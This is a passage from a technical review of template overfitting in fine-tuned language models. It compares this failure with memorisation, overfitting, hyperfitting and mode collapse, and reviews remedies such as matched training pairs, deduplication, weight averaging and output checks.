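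Correct phrases used as controls should come from the same model's answers, so that the style is the same. But the model may have harmlessly copied some of those too, which would make the baseline too high. Phrases from the base model's answers to the same prompts avoid this problem, provided that the fine-tuning data were not in its pre-training set. The base model writes in a different style, though, so its phrases may match the fine-tuning data too rarely and make copying look more common than it is. Mistaken phrases that match far more often than both kinds of control phrase would be convincing evidence of copying.

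### Tracing one suspicious output

For the summary that gave a food distributor's revenue as €4.2 million, the firm could proceed as follows:

1. Find candidate neighbours. Search for the figure in all its formats, then use BM25 and embedding search to find similar paragraphs and summaries. If the list is long, rank it by influence, contrasting the faulty summary with a version that leaves the revenue out.
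2. Compare with the base model. Give both models the same paragraph and the summary up to "revenue of €", and record the probability of "4.2". If the base model already rates it as highly, fine-tuning is not the cause.
3. Remove all the candidates that contain the figure, along with their near-duplicates. In a separate copy of the training set, remove the same number of food-distributor summaries that have other figures.
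4. Retrain from the same base model on the full set and on both reduced sets, with the same settings and several random seeds. Training varies from run to run, so a change in a single run may be noise.
5. Test the new models on the original paragraph and on others like it, and record both the figures they write and the probability of "4.2".

If the figure came from the candidates, models trained without them should produce it much less often, while models trained without other summaries should still produce it often. The firm could strengthen the test by changing €4.2 million to €5.7 million in the candidates instead of deleting them. If a model then wrote €5.7 million for the new distributor, the candidates would almost certainly be the source.

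The models might also stop writing €4.2 million but invent another revenue figure. In that case, the number came from the candidates, but the models can still learn the sentence around it from the remaining summaries. Only another run, with the revenue sentences removed from the training summaries, would show whether those sentences are the cause.

It would be evidence against copying if, across repeated runs, the model were about as likely to produce the figure when trained without the candidates as when trained without the comparison summaries. Missed near-duplicates would produce the same result, so the firm should search the remaining data again for reworded copies before accepting it.

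## Is it memorisation, overfitting or something else?

Template overfitting resembles several known failures, including memorisation and ordinary overfitting, but it isn't identical to either. A developer can't reliably detect it by checking which training texts the model can recite, as they could with memorisation, or by looking for a rising loss on held-out examples, as they could with ordinary overfitting.

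### Two definitions of memorisation

Extractive memorisation means that a model reproduces a training text from too little input. A typical test gives the model the opening of a training text and checks whether the model continues it word for word. The test takes little compute, but a model can sometimes complete a text that was not in its training data, as Liu and colleagues found when they deleted passages from the data and retrained the model.

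Counterfactual memorisation is the difference that including an example in the training set makes. For a training text $x$, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it as

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}[M(A(S), x)] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}[M(A(S), x)]$$

$S$ is a random subset of the training data, $A(S)$ is a model trained on that subset, and $M$ is the share of tokens in $x$ that the model predicts correctly. The first average is over models trained on $x$, and the second is over models that were not.

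Zhang and colleagues estimated how much training on a text improves a model's predictions of it. They used three text collections, training 400 small models on random quarters of each. One news report in capital letters scored 0.65, meaning models trained on it predicted 65 percentage points more of its tokens than models that were not. Two articles about newly issued stock options, identical except for details such as company names and prices, scored below 0.04. Leaving out one such article makes little difference because the others teach the same wording. *TRAP* (2026) explains that the comparison cancels out whatever a model would learn about a text from the rest of the data.

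Likewise, each of the firm's several dozen summaries containing €4.2 million would score close to zero, even though together they cause the error. An extraction test could also miss the problem, because a model can reuse one figure without being able to reproduce any whole summary. Both definitions apply to one training text at a time, but a template usually comes from many.

### The neighbourhood effect

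The closest link between memorisation and template overfitting comes from machine translation. Raunak and Menezes (2022), in *Finding Memo*, trained an English-to-German model from scratch on 48.2 million sentence pairs. They counted a pair as memorised if the model could produce the exact training translation from at most the first 75% of the English sentence. Of the 208,242 pairs they checked, 520 (0.25%) met this test.

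Raunak and Menezes then replaced one word at a time in the memorised sentences with another that fit the context. The table shows how often the model still produced the memorised translation. "Early" words are within the part of the sentence that was enough to produce that translation, and "late" words come after it.

| Word replaced | Same translation |
|---|---|
| Late word | 51.65% |
| Early word | 16.65% |
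| First word | 8.00% |

One training example paired the English "Why study in Peru? Spanish Courses" with the German "Warum in Peru studieren?", which leaves out the courses. When Raunak and Menezes replaced "Spanish" with "University", "Short" or "Summer", the model gave the same German sentence. They call this spread of a memorised answer to slightly different inputs the neighbourhood effect. It meets the first two conditions for template overfitting, because the output fits a training example but not the new input. It does not meet the third, because the model was not fine-tuned from a base model.

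The model could still translate the missing words. When the line began with "You" instead of "Why", the German included the Spanish courses. Raunak and Menezes therefore tried putting a symbol in front of each memorised sentence. An exclamation mark produced a new translation for 339 of the 520 sentences, or 65%. For example, the model had left "of Italy" out of its translation of "Victor Emmanuel II of Italy", but included it when the exclamation mark was added. The new translations scored 84.0 on an automatic quality measure, compared with 54.6 for the memorised ones. The exclamation mark worked best of the five symbols tried, so the 65% is a somewhat favourable figure.

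The 52% for late words is less striking than it looks because Raunak and Menezes had selected sentences that the model could translate without seeing the ending. Changing a word near the end was therefore likely to have little effect. The individual cases are better evidence, because the unchanged German translation is plainly wrong for "University Courses".

The neighbours in this experiment also differ from a training sentence by only one word, whereas two paragraphs about different food distributors may have almost no sentences in common. The experiment is good evidence that a memorised answer can displace a correct one the model is able to give, but not that this happens on inputs as different from the training text as template overfitting would require.

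### One source or many

In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured how near-copies in a training set affect memorisation. They used 1,000 unique question-and-answer records and another 100 records in five versions each, with the same question and at most one altered token in the answer. They fine-tuned 1,000 copies of the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, each on a random half of this set. For every pair of records, they calculated how much training on one lowered the loss on the other.

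| | Unique records | Records with near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a record on its own loss | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| Overlap of the model's answer with the training answer (0 to 1) | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

The model reproduced answers much more closely when those answers had near-copies, which is unsurprising because it had seen most of them several times. Each copy mattered less, however. The ratio in the last row is more useful for tracing a template. A high ratio points to one dominant source, while a ratio near 1 means that several examples are interchangeable and a developer would have to remove them together.

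Fine-tuning hundreds of models is practical only for small training sets. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a test that needs no retraining. They split a training text into an opening $p$ and a continuation $s$, then compare the probability of $s$ after $p$ with its average probability after $c$ other openings, $q_1, \dots, q_c$, drawn at random from the training data:

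$$\frac{P(s \mid p)}{\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} P(s \mid q_i)}$$

The ratio is high when the continuation is much more likely after that particular opening than elsewhere, and near 1 when it is about as likely anywhere. In the largest OPT and LLaMA models tested, 55% to 90% of the continuations that earlier tests would have classed as memorised failed this stricter test. On 50 passages from Wikipedia, the score had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorisation.

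The choice of comparison openings matters when the test is used to look for templates. Suppose the firm's model gives "€4.2 million" a probability of 0.6 after one food distributor's paragraph, and an average of 0.02 after randomly chosen training paragraphs. The ratio of 30 suggests that the model associates the figure with that paragraph in particular. But if the average is 0.5 after other food distributors' paragraphs, the ratio is only 1.2, and the model associates the figure with food distributors in general.

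Tiwari and colleagues treat a continuation that is likely after any text as a sign of generalisation. That makes sense for privacy, where the concern is whether a model reveals a particular record. But the firm's problem is that a revenue figure is likely after every paragraph.

### Is it overfitting in the textbook sense?

In textbook overfitting, the training loss keeps falling while the loss on held-out examples rises. Fine-tuned language models can show this pattern. In *FictionalQA* (2025), models trained repeatedly on invented documents learned to recite the last 50 tokens of those documents, and their loss on other invented documents fell and then rose.

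A model's loss can rise without its answers getting worse, though. Ruan and colleagues use the term over-memorisation for a model whose accuracy remains good despite high held-out perplexity, such as the maths model they trained for ten epochs. On ordinary prompts, that model solved only about ten more problems than the three-epoch model, which could be chance, but it scored 1.7 points lower when a harmless sentence was added to the problem.

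Ruan and colleagues found the same pattern in programming. Between the second and tenth epochs, perplexity on the reference programs rose from 1.8 to 4.1, while the share of tasks solved also rose, from 47% to 51%. On science questions, perplexity rose from 4.5 to 40.5 and accuracy from 22% to 25%. The science result is weak evidence, because the questions have four options, so guessing would also score 25%.

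The harm from over-memorisation is also uncertain. The maths model's 2.1-point loss on less familiar tests came partly from a multiple-choice test on which both versions scored below chance, at 17.9% and 12.0%. The models probably often failed to answer in the expected form. Without that test, the loss is about 1.2 points.

*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports a much larger gap between loss and performance. With the same number of updates, Olmo3-7B averaged 17% on hard reasoning tests after one pass through 51,200 worked solutions and 39% after 32 passes through 1,600. Loss on held-out solutions rose substantially with more passes. Some of the improvement came from learning to finish answers within the length limit. Models finished only 24% of their answers after one pass, compared with about 89% after 32.

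More repetition eventually harmed a smaller model. Qwen3-4B's average peaked at 29% after eight epochs and fell to 12% after 128. The model could predict every token of its training solutions long before then, so the training loss could not have shown the decline.

### Hyperfitting

Some models write better after training that looks like severe overfitting. Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, fine-tuned models on just 2,000 short extracts of fiction until the training loss was close to zero. They then had the models continue stories, news and encyclopedia articles, always choosing the most probable token. Human judges compared each continuation with the original text. The table shows how often they rated the model's version at least as good, for the longer continuations, along with the models' perplexity on the human-written openings:

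| Model | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | At least as good before (%) | At least as good after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 245 | 467 | 4.9 | 34.3 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 34 | 545 | 17.1 | 45.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 389 | 25.6 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29 | 255 | 34.4 | 52.4 |

The original models often repeated themselves endlessly when they always chose the most probable token, and hyperfitting largely fixed this. Perplexity rose because the hyperfitted models put nearly all the probability on one token at each step. When a human author had chosen a different word, the model gave that word almost no probability, even if the model's preferred word was equally good.

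Greater confidence alone does not explain the hyperfitted model's better text. In *Beyond Temperature*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) sharpened an original TinyLlama's predictions until they were as concentrated as those of a hyperfitted copy. In the original's text, 60% of two-word sequences were still repeats, compared with 14% in the hyperfitted model's. Hyperfitting had changed which token ranked as most likely in 43% of steps. Adding a fixed bonus for the words that hyperfitting had boosted most made repetition worse, so the new choices depended on the context.

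The hyperfitted models rarely reproduced their training data. Carlsson and colleagues found matches of more than ten tokens in fewer than 2% of outputs, and preventing the models from repeating training passages hardly changed the ratings. Training on the same extracts in a different order changed about 30% of the models' top predictions. A model trained on news wrote better-rated fiction than one trained on fiction, so copying the training stories does not explain the improvement.

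These results do not rule out template overfitting. An invented sum such as "USD 1011 million" is only a few tokens long, so a search for matches of more than ten tokens would miss it. The writing task also gave the models few facts to get right, because stories, unlike company summaries, can include invented numbers. Neither study measured factual accuracy, so neither shows whether a hyperfitted model would use the facts in a passage.

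### What held-out loss can warn of

Held-out loss doesn't reliably show whether a model has overfitted to a template. It may rise only because the model has converged on its own phrasing of good answers, and it may fall even as the model overfits, because the held-out answers often contain the same template.

Ruan and colleagues compared the two usual ways of choosing which version of a model to keep, by lowest validation perplexity or by highest validation accuracy. In a LoRA run, perplexity was lowest at epoch 2 and accuracy was highest at epoch 9. The later version scored 1.3 points higher on familiar tests but 2.7 points lower on less familiar ones, so the rise in perplexity was a useful warning in this case. In a run with PiSSA, a related method, the later version scored 3.0 points higher on familiar tests and the same on unfamiliar ones, so choosing by perplexity would have lowered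 accuracy with no benefit.

Loss is more informative when the input leaves only one correct answer. A summary can be worded in many ways, but if the passage gives revenue of €6.8 million, only that figure is correct. A developer could therefore track the loss on copied figures separately. A rise in that loss is unlikely to be due to different wording. This check would miss figures that the model invents when the passage gives none, so the developer would also need the removal test.

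### How it differs from mode collapse

Mode collapse is too little variety in a model's answers to one prompt. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure it by the chance that two independent answers are the same:

$$C(q) = \sum_a q(a)^2, \qquad R = \frac{C(q)}{C(p)}$$

Here $q(a)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $a$, and $p(a)$ is the share of people who give it. Suppose people divide 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% among four answers, so that $C(p)$ is 0.30. A model that gives those answers 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the time has a $C(q)$ of 0.52 and a ratio of 1.73. A ratio above 1 indicates mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 means the model's answers are too varied.

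Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked for the group's answer to a question. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 examples, all four models had typical ratios within 10% of 1 on all three surveys.

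With small training sets, results could get worse before they improved. One model that started close to 1 rose to 2.22 on one survey before recovering. On programming problems, two models started with solutions more varied than human ones, and two started with less varied solutions. All four moved closer to the human level after fine-tuning.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the variety can be off:

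$$|C(q) - C(p)| \le \sqrt{\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence on the right is the model's expected loss minus the lowest possible expected loss. If this excess is 0.01, the two collision probabilities differ by at most 0.1. Supervised fine-tuning therefore restores the right amount of variety if it brings the model close enough to the distribution of human answers. The guarantee applies to prompts where the excess loss is that small, which may not include a passage unlike those in training.

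A model's answers can vary by the right amount without suiting the input. Suppose 80% of older people and 20% of younger people agree with a statement, and a model answers "agree" 80% of the time for both groups. Within each group, the chance that two answers match is 0.68 for both the people and the model, so the ratio is 1. Yet the model's input dependence is zero, because its answers don't change with age. Similarly, the firm's model could word a summary in 20 different ways and include €4.2 million in every one.

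### A leaked answer or an overbroad rule

Template overfitting has two plausible explanations. The model may carry over content from the answer to a similar training example, as the learning-dynamics account predicts. Or it may have learned a rule that held throughout the training set, such as "a company summary includes revenue", and applied it too widely.

Leaking can sometimes be useful. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026) studies agents that learn control tasks by imitating recorded behaviour. Their performance generally did not drop as validation loss rose, and one proposed explanation is that overfitting helps an agent follow the most similar recording. A movement that worked in a nearly identical situation will often work again, but a revenue figure copied from one company to another will almost always be wrong.

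Some cases in earlier experiments clearly fit one account. The model that warned against "benzodiazepenes" had reused the misspelling from an answer about sleep, and no general rule would produce it. The card-playing models had learned a rule, because they found correct solutions under the old value of 10, and copying the solution to another hand would usually have given the wrong cards. In Li and Liu's financial summaries, the sentence about cash flow may come from a rule and the digits from either memory or habit.

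A test from cognitive science offers a cleaner separation. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021) describes a "partial exposure" design, in which a learner sees three of the four combinations of two features and has to classify the fourth. For the firm, the training set could look like this:

| Document | Company | Summary includes revenue |
|---|---|---|
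| Annual report | Food distributor | Yes |
| Annual report | Software firm | Yes |
| Press release | Software firm | No |
| Press release | Food distributor | Not in training |

A model that has learned the rule will leave revenue out of a summary of a food distributor's press release, because the rule requires revenue only for annual reports. A model that relies on overall similarity should include revenue about half the time, because the press release shares its industry with one kind of example and its format with another. To make the test fair, the developer would need to balance the number of examples and check that the base model does not already favour one feature.

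In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (2022), Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues ran this test on small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. When the networks learned the examples through training, they followed the rule every time. When the examples appeared only in the input, the networks chose by similarity. Fine-tuning changes weights, so the first result favours the overbroad rule as the explanation.

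However, Chan and colleagues trained those networks from scratch on artificial pairs of features. They also tested pre-trained language models, but only by putting examples in the prompt. A 70-billion-parameter model partly followed the rule, while a 1-billion-parameter model relied almost entirely on similarity. Nobody has shown which tendency dominates when a developer fine-tunes a pre-trained model on a few thousand company summaries.

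The two accounts may also be less distinct than they seem. *How do we generalize?* (2021), a review of research on people and animals, describes a long-running debate about whether following a rule is just judging similarity by a single feature. The same could be true of a language model. If training on one annual report affected the model's answers for all other annual reports equally and for press releases not at all, the model would appear to be following a rule.

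A developer could test how widely the model gives the same answer by using passages that resemble the training examples to different degrees. If stock figures are equally common across all annual reports but don't appear in press releases, the model is responding to document type rather than overall similarity. The developer could also retrain the model without the training examples closest to the test passages, while keeping more distant examples of the same format. A leaked figure should then become rare, but a sentence produced by a general rule should still appear.

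## What reduces it, and at what cost?

Developers can address template overfitting by changing the training data, changing how the model trains, or checking what it writes. Deleting the training summaries that contain €4.2 million may remove a leaked figure, but the model will probably keep following an overly broad rule about including revenue until some training summaries leave revenue out. Most experiments on such remedies measure accuracy or verbatim memorisation, and either can improve while the model still follows a template.

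### Similar prompts with different answers

The most direct change to the data is to pair a training paragraph with a near-copy that needs a different summary. For example, one version includes a sentence giving revenue of €6.8 million, and its summary reports the figure, while the other omits the sentence and its summary leaves revenue out. The company, industry and format are the same in both, so the model cannot use them to predict which summary to write. If it also ignores the revenue sentence, the best it can do is give each continuation a probability of 0.5, which adds 0.69 to the loss where the summaries diverge. Using the sentence can bring that loss close to zero.

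*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested such pairs on question answering. Each question came with one text that contained the answer and an edited version that did not. The model had to answer from the first and say "I don't know" when given the second. Some questions needed facts from several passages, and others from only one.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on matched pairs of both kinds. For comparison, they also trained it on mismatched data, in which all the answerable examples were of one kind and all the unanswerable ones were of the other. The table gives percentages, and "both right" means that the model answered correctly from the full text and declined to answer from the edited one:

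| Training data | Test questions | Both right | Answered without evidence | Declined despite evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Several passages | 30.0 | 56.6 | 6.5 |
| None | One passage | 39.5 | 45.4 | 6.0 |
| Answer several, decline one | Several passages | 27.4 | 63.4 | 2.6 |
| Answer several, decline one | One passage | 31.5 | 1.4 | 61.7 |
| Answer one, decline several | Several passages | 0.0 | 3.3 | 95.6 |
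| Answer one, decline several | One passage | 14.7 | 83.2 | 1.1 |
| Matched pairs | Several passages | 61.0 | 18.1 | 10.6 |
| Matched pairs | One passage | 75.3 | 13.7 | 7.7 |

When the data was mismatched, the model mostly learned to decline one kind of question and answer the other, regardless of what the text contained. The firm could make the same mistake by taking all its summaries without revenue from press releases and all those with revenue from annual reports. It needs both kinds of summary for each type of document.

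*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar form of balance. In one of its skewed training sets, 95% of attorneys but only 5% of paralegals are men. The balanced comparison set has the same share of men in both jobs, so gender no longer predicts occupation.

The proportion of answerable to unanswerable training examples also matters. When Zhang and colleagues trained two Llama models only on answerable examples, the models answered every unanswerable question. Training only on unanswerable examples reduced the "both right" score to zero. An even mix worked best for all three models they tested.

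Matched pairs made needless refusals more common in most of the tests. For Qwen3-1.7B on one-passage questions, the rate rose from 10.8% to 23.6%. Zhang and colleagues report that general abilities did not suffer. This is broadly true of their Llama models, but Qwen3-4B's score on MMLU-Pro fell from 34.9% to 31.0%.

These results come from reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for declining and penalised it for answering without evidence. Supervised fine-tuning has no explicit penalty for a particular wrong answer. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) reports that training Mistral-7B only on correct answers did not sharply separate correct answers from the most likely wrong ones. Matched pairs may therefore help less in supervised fine-tuning. Li and Liu suggest matched pairs for financial summaries but did not test them.

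The experiment also measured whether the model answered, not whether it reused training content. On passages that contradicted well-known facts, training on pairs raised the share of answers that followed the passage from 30% to only 47%. Evidently, a model can learn when to answer and still not take the answer from the passage.

### Making the pairs

A pair can also change a fact instead of removing it. *COFFEQA* (2026) gives a language model a passage, a question and a new answer. The model must rewrite the passage to support the new answer, changing only the old answer and any words that depend on it. For the firm, this would mean changing €6.8 million to €7.3 million in both the paragraph and the summary.

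Such examples can be cheap to produce. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2025) used GPT-4o to invent false answers and supporting texts, then used a fresh GPT-4o session to check them. About 29,000 validated examples cost $77.83, roughly a quarter of a cent each. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025), half of the 10,000 synthetic training examples contain statements that contradict common sense, so a model cannot answer them correctly from memory.

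Automatic edits need checking. Zhang and colleagues had a language model remove the answers from 1,000 one-passage texts for their test set, and human reviewers rejected 24% of the results. They made the training examples the same way but without human review. A paragraph that still reveals a company's revenue, paired with a summary that omits it, would teach the model to leave out facts it should report.

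### Varied wording

Varied prompts clearly helped in the card game and Sokoban, and fresh solutions and training on theorems helped in mathematics. None of these experiments counted copied passages, although the two game experiments came close, because the models' wrong answers followed the old rules.

For the firm, rewording the summaries would probably break up stock sentences but not change the figures. A model trained on twenty versions of a sentence that all contain €4.2 million will still learn that figure. Shorter training answers may reduce fabrication, but they can also repeat the same figure.

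### Removing near-duplicates

Deduplication reduces how often training reinforces the same text. *TuneAhead* (2026) measures near-duplicates in a fine-tuning set as the share of all pairs of examples whose similarity reaches a threshold, such as 0.9:

$$\text{Dup} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{j<k}\mathbf{1}\left[\frac{|T_j \cap T_k|}{|T_j \cup T_k|} \ge 0.9\right]$$

$N$ is the number of examples, and $T_j$ is the set of distinct tokens in the prompt and answer of example $j$. The fraction is the number of distinct tokens the two examples share divided by the number that appear in either.

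This measure can easily miss a template. If 40 of the firm's 2,000 examples are near-copies of one another, they form 780 of the 1,999,000 possible pairs, so the ratio is only 0.04%. The threshold is also strict. Two texts with 30 distinct tokens each, 28 of them shared, have a similarity of 28/32, or 0.875, and do not count as duplicates. If 40 different paragraphs have nearly identical summaries, the measure will miss the repetition unless the firm compares the summaries separately.

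The best evidence for deduplication comes from pre-training. *Merlin* (2026) cites research in which removing exact repeats reduced verbatim memorisation about tenfold, and a finding that near-copies contribute about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as exact copies. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) finds that for more capable models, even differently worded texts with the same meaning produce the same gradients. Removing similarly worded texts may therefore help stronger models less.

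Deduplication can also remove useful examples. *Fine-T2I* (2026), which describes a dataset for image generators, warns that methods based on shared wording may delete prompts that use the same template but mean different things. Matched pairs are an extreme case because the two examples differ only in the fact the model must learn to detect. The firm should therefore deduplicate its data before adding matched pairs.

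The firm could also limit how many summaries contain the same revenue figure, even when their wording differs. *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025) adapts deduplication to personal data in a similar way, by removing examples with duplicate email addresses. Limiting repeated figures would make €4.2 million less common but would not teach the model to omit revenue.

### An untrained model as judge

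Schick and Schütze changed the training process to reduce copied phrases. They fine-tuned PEGASUS, a 568-million-parameter summarisation model, on only 10 or 100 examples per task, then used it to generate several outputs for each of 1,000 new inputs. They scored those outputs with a copy of PEGASUS that had no task-specific training, and trained a final model on a selection that favoured the higher-scoring ones.

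The untrained copy tends to assign a low probability to a phrase copied from a training example, because it was not trained on that example. Similarly, the firm's base model is unlikely to predict €4.2 million unless the paragraph contains it.

Schick and Schütze also discarded the 20% of outputs that the untrained model found least likely. They chose this cutoff after a trial in which the lowest-scoring outputs included random telephone numbers and repeated words. Discarding a fixed share would not be enough for a model that fails most of the time. If 82.5% of its summaries contain invented sums, then at least 78% of the summaries left after discarding the worst 20% will still contain them.

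The full method raised average word overlap with reference texts from 24.4 to 31.6 on a 100-point scale with 10 training examples, and from 31.9 to 34.5 with 100. The method also added instructions to the prompts, so the judge accounts for only part of the gain. Replacing the untrained judge with the fine-tuned models lowered scores on two of the three tasks tested. Schick and Schütze did not count copied phrases with and without the method, and stock wording can raise overlap scores.

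The judge can also miss a familiar phrase. "Operating cash flow of USD" is ordinary financial English, so a base model may rate it as natural in a company summary. The number after it is more likely to be rated as unnatural, but it barely affects the score of a long summary.

### Stopping before the model memorises

Slack and Al Moubayed found that memorisation often rose before models reached their best validation results, so they looked for an earlier signal to stop training. Their score measures what share of the four-, five- and six-token sequences in a training text also appear in the model's continuation of it, in any order. Texts that the model later memorised usually had higher scores beforehand. After trying several thresholds, Slack and Al Moubayed chose to stop training when the average score over the training set exceeded 20%.

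They also tested a penalty on short sequences that the fine-tuned model finds much more likely than the base model does:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \lambda \sum_{g} \left[\max\{0,\; p_\theta(g) - p_{\theta_0}(g) - \tau\}\right]^2$$

Here $p_\theta(g)$ and $p_{\theta_0}(g)$ are the probabilities that the fine-tuned and base models give to sequence $g$, $\tau$ is the increase allowed without a penalty, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.1, the base model gives a sequence a probability of 0.05, and the fine-tuned model gives it 0.65. The excess is then 0.5, and the sequence adds $0.25\lambda$ to the loss. If the fine-tuned model gave it 0.12 instead, the sequence would add nothing, because the increase of 0.07 is less than $\tau$.

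A third method, Goldfish, leaves randomly chosen tokens out of the loss so that the model does not train on every token of a passage. The table averages the results for six models with 2.8 to 70 billion parameters. The performance gap is the difference from the best result achieved without any of these methods:

| Method | Training texts memorised (%) | Performance gap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.44 | 0 |
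| Early stopping | 8.29 | 7.80 |
| Goldfish | 6.05 | 5.18 |
| Penalty on short sequences | 5.45 | 4.95 |

The penalty does best on both measures, but it requires running the base model alongside the one in training. Early stopping requires no change to the loss function, but it reduces performance the most.

These methods may do less for template overfitting. Slack and Al Moubayed checked their score after each epoch, which may be too late, since Li and Liu's models had already learned to invent sums after one. The penalty applies only to training texts, and the mistake occurs on other paragraphs. In the firm's training set, each revenue figure appears in its own paragraph, so the base model may already give it a high probability there, and the penalty would then be small.

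Financial phrases were among the least memorised kinds of text in Slack and Al Moubayed's study, but Li and Liu's financial models reused stock phrases in almost every summary. The studies used different models and data, but the difference in their results is a reason to measure template reuse separately from verbatim memorisation.

LoRA did not prevent template overfitting in Li and Liu's models. Self-distillation has not been tested against it, and filtering by reward variance applies only to reinforcement learning.

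### Averaging with the base model

A developer can also weaken the effect of fine-tuning after it has finished. Hao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, took a weighted average of each weight before and after fine-tuning:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\tau)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \tau\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

In this formula, $\tau$ is the share given to the fine-tuned model. The researchers fine-tuned three models on the Dolly instruction dataset, and GPT-4 scored their answers to 80 sets of open-ended questions from 1 to 10. The penalty in the table discourages large weights during training:

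| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With penalty | With penalty and averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.68 | 5.84 | 5.96 |
| Qwen2-7B | 6.57 | 6.81 | 7.10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.52 | 6.59 | 6.83 |

Averaging improved all three models by only 0.12 to 0.29 points beyond the penalty. Averaged Llama models also had a better balance between these scores and performance on two tests of general knowledge and common sense.

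Hao and colleagues explain the improvement as a trade-off between two kinds of error, which a single weight can illustrate. Suppose its ideal value for the new task is 10 and its value in the base model is 6. Fine-tuning gives 10 on average, but the result varies with the training sample, with a standard deviation of 3. The expected squared error is then 16 for the base model and 9 for the fine-tuned one. For the average, it is

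$$16(1-\tau)^2 + 9\tau^2$$

which falls to 5.76 when $\tau$ is 0.64. Averaging thus reduces errors that come from accidents in the training sample.

The frequent appearance of €4.2 million among the firm's food distributors may be such an accident, but the habit of including revenue is not, because the model would also learn it from another sample of similar summaries. Averaging could still weaken the habit enough to change the output, but it would also weaken the house style. Hao and colleagues measured answer quality and did not look for copied content.

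The method is easy to try with LoRA. If fine-tuning added a correction $BA$ to a weight matrix $W_0$, the average is $W_0 + \tau BA$. The firm can lower $\tau$ in steps, without retraining, and run the same test passages at each setting.

### Checking values and changing the decoding

A program can compare every figure in a summary with the source before anyone sees it. If a figure is missing from the source, the program can request another summary, delete the sentence containing it, or send the summary to a person. This addresses invented figures whatever their cause. Li and Liu's checker seldom missed an invented currency sum, though it also flagged some acceptable summaries.

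Such a check will accept a company's costs reported as revenue if the number appears in the source, and it may reject a correct total that the model calculated from two stated amounts. It also can't detect omissions, such as a nodule missing from a scan report.

Li and Liu suggest several other safeguards that they did not test. One is to send passages without absolute amounts to the base model. Judging from their published counts, this routing would reduce flagged summaries from 199 of 240 to 84 for the writing-only model, and from 218 to 111 for the mixed model. Almost all the remaining errors would be on passages that contain amounts. The routed summaries would also lack the style that the firm fine-tuned its model to produce.

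The proposed routing rule treats a passage as containing an amount of money if it has a dollar sign followed by digits, or a number followed by "million", "billion" or "USD". It would therefore wrongly include a passage about "2 million customers" and miss one that gives revenue as "€913,000".

Two other suggested fixes are blocking known stock phrases and flagging figures to which the model gives a probability below 0.8. Blocking "operating cash flow of USD" would affect 97% of the writing-only model's summaries, so nearly all of them would need review. The threshold could miss well-learned templates, because the model may give a copied figure a very high probability.

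Another proposal, contrastive decoding, compares the model's behaviour under two prompts. One is the normal request for a summary, and the other encourages the model to include specific sums. Subtracting a share $\alpha$ of the second set of logits from the first should suppress stock figures:

$$\text{logit}_{\text{new}} = \text{logit}_{\text{normal}} - \alpha\,\text{logit}_{\text{disturbed}}$$

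Suppose a stock figure has a logit of 5 under the normal prompt and 7 under the second prompt, while a faithful continuation has 4 and 2. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the stock figure's score falls to 1.5 and the faithful continuation's to 3, so the model avoids the invented figure. But a correct figure from the passage may also become more likely under the second prompt. If its logits are 6 and 8, its score falls to 2, and the model leaves out a fact it should report.

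### Choosing among several summaries

Cross-input scoring could help choose the best of several summaries. The model writes a few, the base model scores each sentence against the right paragraph and against others, and the program selects summaries whose sentences fit the right paragraph best. Schick and Schütze used a related judge, but it scored each output only against its own input.

To penalize stock sentences, the program would need to use the average or the lowest of a summary's sentence scores instead of the total. Suppose the log-likelihood of a sentence about two new depots is 9 higher under the right paragraph than under the others, while a stock sentence about revenue fits all of them equally. The total is 9 with or without the stock sentence, but adding it lowers the average from 9 to 4.5 and the lowest score from 9 to 0.

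Selection works only if at least one summary is faithful. If each attempt independently had an 82.5% chance of containing an invented sum, all eight would contain one about 21% of the time. Repeated attempts on the same passage are unlikely to be independent, so the real figure could be much higher. Generating and scoring eight summaries also takes far more compute than generating one.

### Templates with slots

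An older approach keeps the template but takes every value from the input. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *TempLM*, converted a fine-tuned BART model into a set of explicit templates for describing structured data. The system works in several steps:

1. BART writes descriptions of many inputs, such as "Aromi is a Chinese restaurant".
2. The system replaces values with slots, giving "[name] is a [food] restaurant".
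3. It keeps the templates that BART finds likely across many inputs and tries to repair parts that do not generalise.
4. For a new input, it fills in the suitable templates and uses the result that BART rates most likely.

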